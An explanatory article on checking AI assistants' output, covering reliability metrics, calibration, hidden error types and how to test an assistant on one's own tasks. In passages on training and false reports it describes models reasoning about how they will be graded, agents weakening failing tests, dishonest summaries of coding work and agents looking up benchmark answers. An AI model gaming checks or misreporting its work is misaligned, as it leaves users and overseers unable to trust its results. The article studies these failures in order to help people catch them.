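# Checking the Work of AI Assistants: Reliability, the Cost of Verification and the Design of Review

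## What AI assistants can do, and why their output still needs checking

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers requests or carries out tasks for a user. When it takes many steps by itself, such as searching files, running programs and correcting its own code, people usually call it an agent. Assistants now write software, draft reports and prove theorems, but someone still has to check whether the results are right.

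Checking an AI assistant's work can be hard even when the work passes its tests. In the essay *The Verification Problem*, the owner of a software product describes having two agents rebuild part of it, one writing the fixes and the other reviewing them. The owner also read the code. An agent then wrote a full test plan covering individual pieces of code, how the pieces worked together, and the whole product running in a web browser. Every test passed. The owner still clicked through the product by hand, as a customer would, and found that a new customer without a subscription could not sign up. A passing test confirms that software does what the test checks, and none of these tests checked that case. A single anecdote can't show how often this happens, though few readers who have used coding agents will find it strange.

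As of December 2026, the strongest AI assistants often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research group Epoch AI looked at 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of Codex, its coding assistant, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each contributor's accepted work for a day would have taken an experienced developer without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours for a small but growing share of these contributor-days. The finding therefore rests partly on the judgement of the systems under study.

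The programmer Simon Willison describes a bigger example, an AI-written change of more than a million lines that moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Bun's developers gained confidence in the code from a test suite with a million assertions (statements that must hold when the program runs) and from adversarial review (trying to break the code). When something went wrong, they fixed the process that generated the code instead of patching the code by hand. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026, and barely anyone noticed. The tests had a different origin from those in the sign-up case, where an agent wrote them as part of the same job. Bun's tests did not depend on the programming language, so the developers could use them to check that the new version behaved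 like the old one.

In mathematics, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The volume of results is now also a problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and it sorted the results into 372 groups. Less than a day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

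OpenAI's notes warned that results without a formal, computer-checkable version might contain errors, as *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reported at the time. The three withdrawn papers had a sign error and no formal version. But a formal version does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Of OpenAI's results, 290 came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could have assumed that it did.

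Three withdrawals out of 722 is less than half of one percent. This counts only errors found within a day, so the true rate could be higher. Even with an exact rate for the collection, a mathematician who wants to build on one manuscript would still need to know whether that manuscript is correct.

### Accuracy, reliability and errors that give no sign

*Accuracy* is the share of tasks in a given set that a system gets right. Two assistants with the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. Suppose each extracts the renewal dates from 100 contracts and gets 90 right, an accuracy of 90%. The first makes mistakes only on the ten contracts whose renewal depends on a condition, so a user who has learned this can read those ten and trust the rest. The second's mistakes could be in any of the contracts, so its user has to read all 100 or accept some errors.

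*Reliability* covers what that average leaves out: how consistently, robustly and predictably a system gets things right, and how bad its failures are. The definition draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned it into twelve measurements in four groups:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it repeats the same task?
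- Robustness: does it cope when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its results?
- Safety: when it fails, how much harm does it do?

They applied the measurements to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA tests a general assistant on web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps, while τ-bench simulates customer service tasks such as refunds and booking changes. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but reliability rose only a little, and more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They mostly handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when an instruction was reworded. The current gap between accuracy and reliability is uncertain,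 because stronger models have appeared since and two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what people ask for.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. Their *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version of the study, makes this argument in response to the objection that users could perhaps live with unpredictable failures from an agent that is right 99% of the time. For now, that objection is strongest where errors do little harm. The three researchers concede that a straight-line projection of their own data would put agents at full reliability within three years. In their judgement, progress will be slower, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

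Errors also differ in whether anyone notices them. A *visible failure* produces an obvious sign, such as a crash, a failed test or an agent's report that it could not open a file. A *silent defect* passes the visible checks and gives no sign that anything is wrong. Logic bugs are a well-known family of silent defects in software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they occur when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The sign-up fault was a logic bug, because the program ran without failing but turned customers away.

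*Verification cost* is the time, money and expertise needed to establish whether an output is right. The *catch rate* is the share of errors in reviewed output that the reviewer finds. An *escaped error* is one that gets past review and that somebody then acts on.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant produces 200 outputs, of which 190 are right. Four of the ten errors are visible failures, and the user throws those outputs away. A reviewer reads the other 196 at ten minutes each, which takes almost 33 hours, and finds three of the six silent defects, a catch rate of 50%. The reviewer has spent about eleven hours for each error found. The other three errors remain among the 193 outputs that people go on to use, and the user still cannot tell which outputs are wrong.

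### Calibration and discrimination

An obvious remedy is to ask the assistant how sure it is. Whether this helps depends on two properties of its answer that people often confuse.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If an assistant marks 100 answers as 90% certain and about 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To score a whole system, researchers group its answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

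*Discrimination* is the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. For example, an assistant might give three right answers, with confidences of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 80% and 40%. The right answer ranks higher in five of the six pairs, and the exception is the right answer at 70% against the wrong one at 80%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1.0, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

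A system can do very well on calibration and still have no discrimination. If an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its calibration is perfect. But its discrimination is 0.5, because every pair of one right and one wrong answer is tied on confidence, and a tie counts as half. The user knows that about 20 answers are wrong but can't tell which ones from the confidence scores.

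A second assistant might also get 80 out of 100. It marks 50 answers as 98% certain, and 49 of them are right. It marks the other 50 as 62% certain, and 31 of those are right. This assistant is perfectly calibrated too, but its discrimination is about 0.78. A user who checks only the less certain half will see 19 of the 20 errors. For someone with limited time to review, discrimination is the more valuable property. Even a badly overconfident assistant can be useful if its wrong answers reliably have lower confidence scores than its right ones, because the user can learn which scores are low enough to need checking.

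Progress on calibration and discrimination has been uneven. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks, but on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended, it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. So an assistant's overall confidence may now be a fair guide to its overall error rate but still a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Errors in the tests can also account for part of the measured problem. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and calibration scores on τ-bench rose when the researchers dropped the tasks with known errors.

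### Polish as a lost signal

People who can't check everything have always judged work by how finished it looks. Consistent formatting, clean prose and tidy charts used to take effort, and someone who took that trouble had usually taken some over the contents too. An assistant can produce the same polish in minutes, whether or not anyone has checked the contents. *The Verification Problem* goes as far as to call a finished look evidence of nothing. That is a little strong, since a sloppy document is still a bad sign, but polish is now a poor guide to whether the work was done carefully.

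In June 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations, including UBS and Britain's National Health Service, said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, attributed the errors to AI. The organisations could compare the claims with what they already knew, but most readers could hardly avoid judging the report by how polished it looked.

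People are more inclined to believe material that is easy to read, according to research cited by Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision aids. In Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Feigh compares an assistant to a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work "in the same confident voice" and gives few clues about where to look. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the computer scientist Dan Klein offers one reason, which is that developers optimise their systems for speed, user satisfaction and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Klein also runs the technical side of an AI company whose product competes with others, but his argument doesn't depend on that. As crude errors become rarer, a growing share of the remaining errors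 appear in text that reads well.

### Two older accounts of the problem

Engineers met a version of this problem in chemical plants and cockpits decades ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. The operator's own skill fades without practice. Bainbridge also warned that a controller can compensate for a fault so smoothly that nobody notices until the plant is beyond control, which is why "automatic systems should fail obviously." The parallel with AI assistants is limited because Bainbridge's operators had to follow a computer's decisions as it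 made them, which was impossible, whereas someone reviewing a report or a piece of code can stop and spend a day on it. The reviewer's difficulty is mostly finding the time and effort to check the work, and keeping enough knowledge to judge it.

Two years later David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, turned to computer programs that gave expert advice, such as medical diagnoses. The user of such a program gathers the data, receives a solution, and answers for the outcome. The user is formally allowed to overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers. Woods expected people to drift towards rejecting everything or giving up the decision altogether. He called this a double bind of responsibility and authority, because the machine in effect decides while the person remains responsible. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist, by contrast, generally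 hands over both responsibility and authority. Woods also asked how well people can tell a machine's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, and how much expertise that takes, and reported that very little was known. He separated a reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong from the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before accepting anything. A high catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can tell them apart, since a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. Feigh applies the double bind to today's assistants and argues that an employer who holds workers accountable for AI-assisted output should also give them the time, training and authority to check it.

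## The kinds of error that pass for good work

A quick look at an assistant's work regularly misses six kinds of error. The assistant may invent a fact or a source, cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, or leave something important out of a summary. It may write code that passes its tests but breaks a requirement, do good work on a request it has misread, or say it finished or tested something when it did not. How developers train and grade these systems explains much of this.

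### Why assistants produce convincing errors

An assistant runs on a language model, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This training favours likely text, and a likely sentence can be false. Sentences that give a company's founding year are very common, but the year for one obscure firm may appear in the training text once or never. The model can easily produce such a sentence about that firm, but it will get the year right only by luck. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. A model that can't tell the two apart for some type of fact will also generate false statements of that type, even without any special fault.

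Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while an admission scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

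*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want the owners of such tests to change the scoring. They don't expect extra tests for invented answers to help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. An experiment in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this approach. A moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers, and performance didn't suffer severely, particularly in larger models. But the argument about guessing covers only errors that a model could have avoided by declining to answer, so it doesn't explain why a summary leaves out a vital detail.

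Developers also train models on tasks that a program can score automatically, such as coding exercises with a set of tests, and reward them for passing. If the tests don't cover a requirement, code that fails to meet it gets the same reward as code that does. In their written reasoning, some models now consider how someone will grade or reward their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which the company calls "verbalized metagaming". Such reasoning doesn't prove that a model cheats, but it is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards a passing grade.

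### Invented facts and sources

A senior crown prosecutor in England cited a precedent that did not exist, and two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report that the Guardian understood the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Legal citations have a regular form, so a model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that never existed. People usually call such an invention a *hallucination*, although some tests use the word for any wrong answer.

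Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 712 about a year earlier (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The quarterly count has since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in a little over half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total very high.

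The count leaves out any fake that nobody noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. A decision can also come months after the filing, so the latest figures partly describe the assistants of early 2026.

Few readers of a scientific paper have as much reason to look up a citation as an opponent in court does. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and among small, early-career teams. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them.

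Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, one of the more informative measurements of current models, tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. When Argon failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 4% of the time and otherwise mostly declined to answer. The figure is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that were wrong.

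The test also has a net score, which adds right answers, subtracts wrong ones and ignores refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. On the same assumption, it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. So the most accurate model gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Leaving out refusals, roughly one in four of Fable 5.1's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. These are hard questions, and Artificial Analysis removed the ones that most models could already answer, so error rates on everyday questions should be much lower.

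A quick search usually exposes an invented source. If a legal database or library catalogue ought to hold an item and doesn't, the item probably doesn't exist. Invented facts without a source are harder to spot. An exact figure or date about an obscure subject deserves suspicion, because the real one is least likely to appear in the model's training data.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

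Confirming that a source exists does not catch a false account of its contents. In January 2026 a lawyer in Delaware filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool, and the other side pointed out fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The judge, Will (2026), writes in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. The lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real. One was a real decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, but the brief cited it for a general principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries that the decision does not contain.

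*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not sanction the firm. Charlotin's database records fabricated and misrepresented case law separately, and some filings contain both.

Assistants probably cite real sources for claims those sources don't support for much the same reason that they invent sources. When a user wants support for a sentence, the assistant can find or recall a document on the right subject, and the most likely text to follow is a statement that the document supports the sentence, whether or not it does. Rewriting can cause the same error if it changes a claim but keeps the citation.

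This error is common in AI search. In September 2026 Haus Research, an auditing group, checked 1,826 citations that the search service Perplexity had given for factual claims about 210 technology companies. For 34.7% of them, the page would not open or contained none of the cited figures, according to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026). This percentage combines two faults, and a page that won't open may once have supported the claim. But a page can also contain the right number without supporting the sentence, and a search for figures would miss that.

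The newest large test of how assistants report news is from October 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Missing, misleading or incorrect attributions caused serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy issues, such as outdated information or invented details. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributed largely to poor sourcing. The EBU was still using the study to press for AI regulation in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*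 (2026).

A mismatched source typically covers the right topic but doesn't contain the particular point. Another warning sign is a precise claim cited to a long document with no page or passage given, since the reader has no specific text to compare it with.

### Omissions from summaries

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In a Yale School of Medicine study described by Axios, first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI-generated drafts. The students generally kept up the quality of their notes, but the AI drafts often omitted important details, including how long a symptom had lasted. A three-day cough calls for different investigations than a three-month cough, and a doctor who reads only the note can't tell that anyone mentioned the duration.

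Any summary has to leave most things out, and an assistant that doesn't know what the reader will use it for may omit something important. Training on likely text probably makes this more common, because it favours what summaries of similar documents usually contain. Suppose an assistant summarises a 40-page lease and gives the rent, deposit and term correctly, but leaves out an unusual clause that lets the landlord end the lease at 60 days' notice when selling the building. A tenant who checks each sentence of the summary against the lease will find nothing wrong.

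Reliable error rates for omissions are scarce, partly because someone must decide what a summary should have contained before counting what is missing. The most useful sign of an omission is a summary that reads more simply than its subject. For example, a summary may have left something out if it mentions no exceptions in a contract, no dates in a medical history or no dissenters on a committee.

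### Code that passes its tests but breaks a requirement

The agent's own tests missed the sign-up fault described in the previous section. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. If it never considers customers without a subscription, it will neither handle them in the code nor write a test for them. Training against automatic checks makes this problem worse because it rewards the agent for passing whatever tests exist.

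Some newer coding tests try to measure more than whether code passes. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The changes that fell short may not all contain silent defects, since some may have failed in obvious ways and a maintainer can also reject working code for being hard to maintain.

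A reviewer can suspect this kind of error when the tests follow the structure of the code more closely than the wording of the request. If the request says that refunds over £500 need a manager's approval and no test mentions £500, the passing tests don't check that rule. Edits to existing tests are another warning sign, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report that programmers missed planted defects of this kind, often while feeling confident.

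### Correct work on a misread request

An assistant can also do good work on a task the user didn't intend. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on real coding sessions in which failures came from mismatches between what developers intended and what agents understood, built or reported. In their own interviews, people said they wrote shorter, vaguer prompts when they weren't paying much attention. The users who leave the most open to interpretation may therefore also be the least likely to check how the assistant interpreted their prompts.

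*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a related problem. Full Fact put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks, including some about rules that differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. Several models presented the rules of one part of the country as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact treats this as a missing caveat, but a user in Scotland who receives an accurate account of the rules in England still doesn't have an answer to their question.

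Requests nearly always leave something out, and an assistant tends to fill the gap with the most common interpretation. Grading probably encourages it to go ahead without asking, because in a test with one fixed answer per task, asking the user a question scores no higher than answering "I don't know".

Checking the details won't reveal that the assistant misread the request, because the details are right. If a manager asks for "sales by region", meaning the region of the sales office, and the assistant groups sales by where the customers live, every number will still match the records. The sign to look for is a choice the assistant made without mentioning it, such as a definition, a date range or a currency. A misreading is easiest to catch where the assistant restates the task, which readers tend to skip.

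### False reports that a task was done or tested

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a short account of what it did. The model generates this account like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the record of the agent's actions. "All tests pass" is a very likely ending for a report on a coding task, whether or not the tests ran. A confident report may also earn a better grade from a person or program that doesn't check the work itself.

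Anthropic measures how often a model's summary of its coding work is dishonest. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation of the models, reports that in June 2026 the rate was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The improvement is very large, but a rate as high as 65.2% suggests that the test concentrates on situations where a false report is more likely, so neither figure is likely to be the rate in ordinary use.

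But failures persisted in ordinary use. The same documentation identifies six recurring patterns of failure in 886 real sessions from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that the model sometimes presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic reported that its tests of a later model, Claude Opus 5, found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Honesty doesn't always improve with each release. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

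False reports are among the easier errors to catch when the agent keeps a log. If the agent says it tested the code, the log should show a test run after the last change. Reviewers also have reason to open the log when a report describes a successful result without giving any output, file or count as evidence.

### Which errors have become rare, and which are only harder to see

Error rates may be falling so fast that this list will soon be out of date. The lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's recall test was 17% in an earlier 2026 version and is 4% now, although the questions have changed. OpenAI also reported a steep drop on its own measure, but revised the numbers within hours of publishing them. According to Fortune (2026), its launch page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, then 2% and 9.4%. The revision is a reason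 to distrust the exact figures, but in both versions the newer model's rate was lower by about two-thirds or more.

Chatbots have also become fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results fared worse. In Full Fact's test, no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions.

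So the objection is largely right about crude inventions. A user of a strong current assistant should see far fewer nonexistent court cases than a user in 2025 did, and probably fewer false claims that work is finished. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon shows that the choice of model still matters a good deal here.

The evidence of progress is much weaker for misused sources, omissions and misread requests. Full Fact still found outdated information presented as current and answers that lacked caveats needed for accuracy. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that three other audits found chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement. Subtle errors may make up a larger share of the remaining errors simply because obvious ones are disappearing, and none of this evidence shows that they are becoming more common.

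The counts also depend on how easy each kind of error is to detect. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, so the fall in Charlotin's figures probably reflects a real fall in fake cases. To detect a false account of a real case, someone has to read the case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that courts recognise both the plain fakes and the "trickier" misstatements of real decisions. A judge or opponent who finds that every citation exists may well stop there, and misstatements that go unnoticed never enter Charlotin's database.

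## Testing how reliable an assistant is on your own tasks

Counts of errors in court filings and published papers leave out every error that nobody noticed. A user can get round this by giving an assistant work to which the user already knows the answers, and grading everything that comes back. The result applies to the user's own kind of work, which no public ranking can promise. The procedure has six steps:

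1. Collect representative tasks with known answers.
2. Run each task several times.
3. Reword the requests and run them again.
4. Record how confident the assistant says it is.
5. Grade how serious each error is, as well as whether the answer is right.
6. Repeat the test when the model changes.

### Choosing the tasks

Suppose an accounts office wants an assistant to match supplier invoices to purchase orders. The staff could test it on 60 invoices drawn at random from last year's files, where they already know the correct matches. The draw should be random because people who pick examples by hand tend to pick tidy ones. The staff could also add 20 awkward cases, such as duplicate invoices and part deliveries. They should report the results for those cases separately, because combining them with the rest would make the assistant look less accurate than it would be on an ordinary day.

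Some tasks, such as writing a summary or a research memo, have no single right answer. For these, the grader can list beforehand the points the work must contain and the mistakes that would make it unusable. Without such a list, a grader who reads only the finished summary will probably miss what it left out.

Answer keys contain errors too. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, the simulated customer service test, because other researchers had found wrong answers and ambiguous instructions in them. When an assistant's answer differs from the key, the grader should check the key before marking the answer wrong. The grader should also recheck some of the answers that match the key, because otherwise every correction will raise the assistant's score.

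The assistant must not be able to look up the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the same team's results, describes three leaks in the team's set-up for GAIA, the test of web browsing and file handling. Each question was stored in the same file as its answer, in a folder the agent could access. The file paths of attachments included the name GAIA, which revealed that the agent was taking a well-known test. In many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers.

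The team closed all three leaks. It also fixed a fault that had made agents look worse than they were. A missing software component had caused them to fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The accounts office should likewise make sure that the assistant can't open last year's ledger, and it should read the logs of a few failures to see whether the set-up caused them.

### What repeated runs show

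Running each task once gives an average success rate, but it can't show whether the assistant would succeed at the same task again. Two measures for repeated runs are *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed.

Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, and the runs are independent. The chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100%. The higher figure is relevant to a mathematician who can run a proof checker on eight attempts and keep whichever passes, but not to a shop using an assistant that gets only one attempt per customer.

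Another assistant might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the other 10%. It would have the same average success rate but need different supervision.

| | Erratic assistant (90% on every task) | Consistent assistant (always right on 90% of tasks, always wrong on 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Value of running a task again | High, if someone can recognise a right answer | None |
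| Sensible supervision | Check every output, or compare several runs | Find the kinds of task that fail and give them to a person |

With the erratic assistant, a user could run each task three times and take the majority answer. At least two of the three runs would be right 97% of the time. With the consistent assistant, all three runs would fail on the same tasks, and if they gave the same wrong answer, their agreement would make the assistant look more trustworthy than it is.

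Real assistants are a mixture of the two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, a model from August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and succeeded on some attempts but not others for the rest. An office that found the same pattern could delegate the first group, keep the second for its staff, and concentrate its checking on the third.

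Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a consistency score. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the assistant's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. With five runs, a task with four successes scores 0.36 and a task with three successes scores 0.04. In the example above, the erratic assistant's long-run score is 0.64 and the consistent assistant's is 1.

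The formula in the study's February 2026 preprint was wrong. It divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from one. But it calculated the variance of the runs with a method meant for estimating a larger population's variance from a sample, which made the result *K*/(*K* − 1) times too large for *K* runs. Whenever the runs disagreed, the ratio exceeded one and the score came out negative. The software changed negative scores to zero, so four successes out of five scored zero, the same as three. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and Princeton University now uses the corrected formula.

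An assistant can also score high for consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the Princeton leaderboard gets 16.7% of tasks right and scores 0.80 for consistency, while one that gets 66.5% right scores 0.69. The score also depends on the number of runs. Over five runs, the erratic assistant would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because all five runs succeed 59% of the time. A comparison of two assistants should therefore use the same number of runs for each.

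### How much a clean record proves

An assistant with a true error rate of 5% would still have a 4.6% chance of matching all 60 invoices correctly. Statisticians usually set an upper limit at the error rate that would produce the observed record only 5% of the time. For 60 correct matches out of 60, that rate *e* satisfies (1 − *e*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives *e* = 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit. For an office that handles 1,000 invoices a month, 60 successes in a row are therefore consistent with almost 50 errors a month. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

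It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that an assistant's error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want at least 99.9% accuracy from an agent that acts alone where the stakes are high. Few offices could run the 3,000 trials needed to show that, and a smaller test without failures wouldn't justify ending their checks on such work.

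The calculation also assumes 60 separate tasks, drawn from the work the assistant will actually do. Running twelve invoices five times each gives 60 runs, but if the assistant always fails on credit notes and none of the twelve is a credit note, repeating them won't reveal the problem. With no failures on twelve tasks, the error rate across tasks could still be as high as about 22%. So someone with a limited budget should generally test more tasks first, then repeat perhaps a third of them to measure consistency.

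### Rewording, confidence and severity

People ask for the same thing in different words, and this can change the result. Rabanser and colleagues used an AI model to write five alternative versions of each request, and divided the agent's accuracy on the reworded requests by its accuracy on the originals. This ratio runs from 0.76 to 0.96 on the Princeton leaderboard. The top-ranked agent has a ratio of 0.84, so an accuracy of 80% on the original requests would fall to about 67% on the reworded ones. An office could ask several colleagues to write each request independently. This is probably a more realistic test than AI paraphrases, since people also differ in what they forget to mention.

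After each task, the tester can ask the assistant how likely its answer is to be right, from 0 to 100%, and record the reply beside the grade. These replies can be scored for discrimination, which is how well the assistant's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard gets 80.0% of tasks right, but its discrimination is only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which answers to check. A small test can measure discrimination only roughly because it contains few errors. If the assistant gets six of 60 invoices wrong, a different confidence rating on one of those six can change the score a lot.

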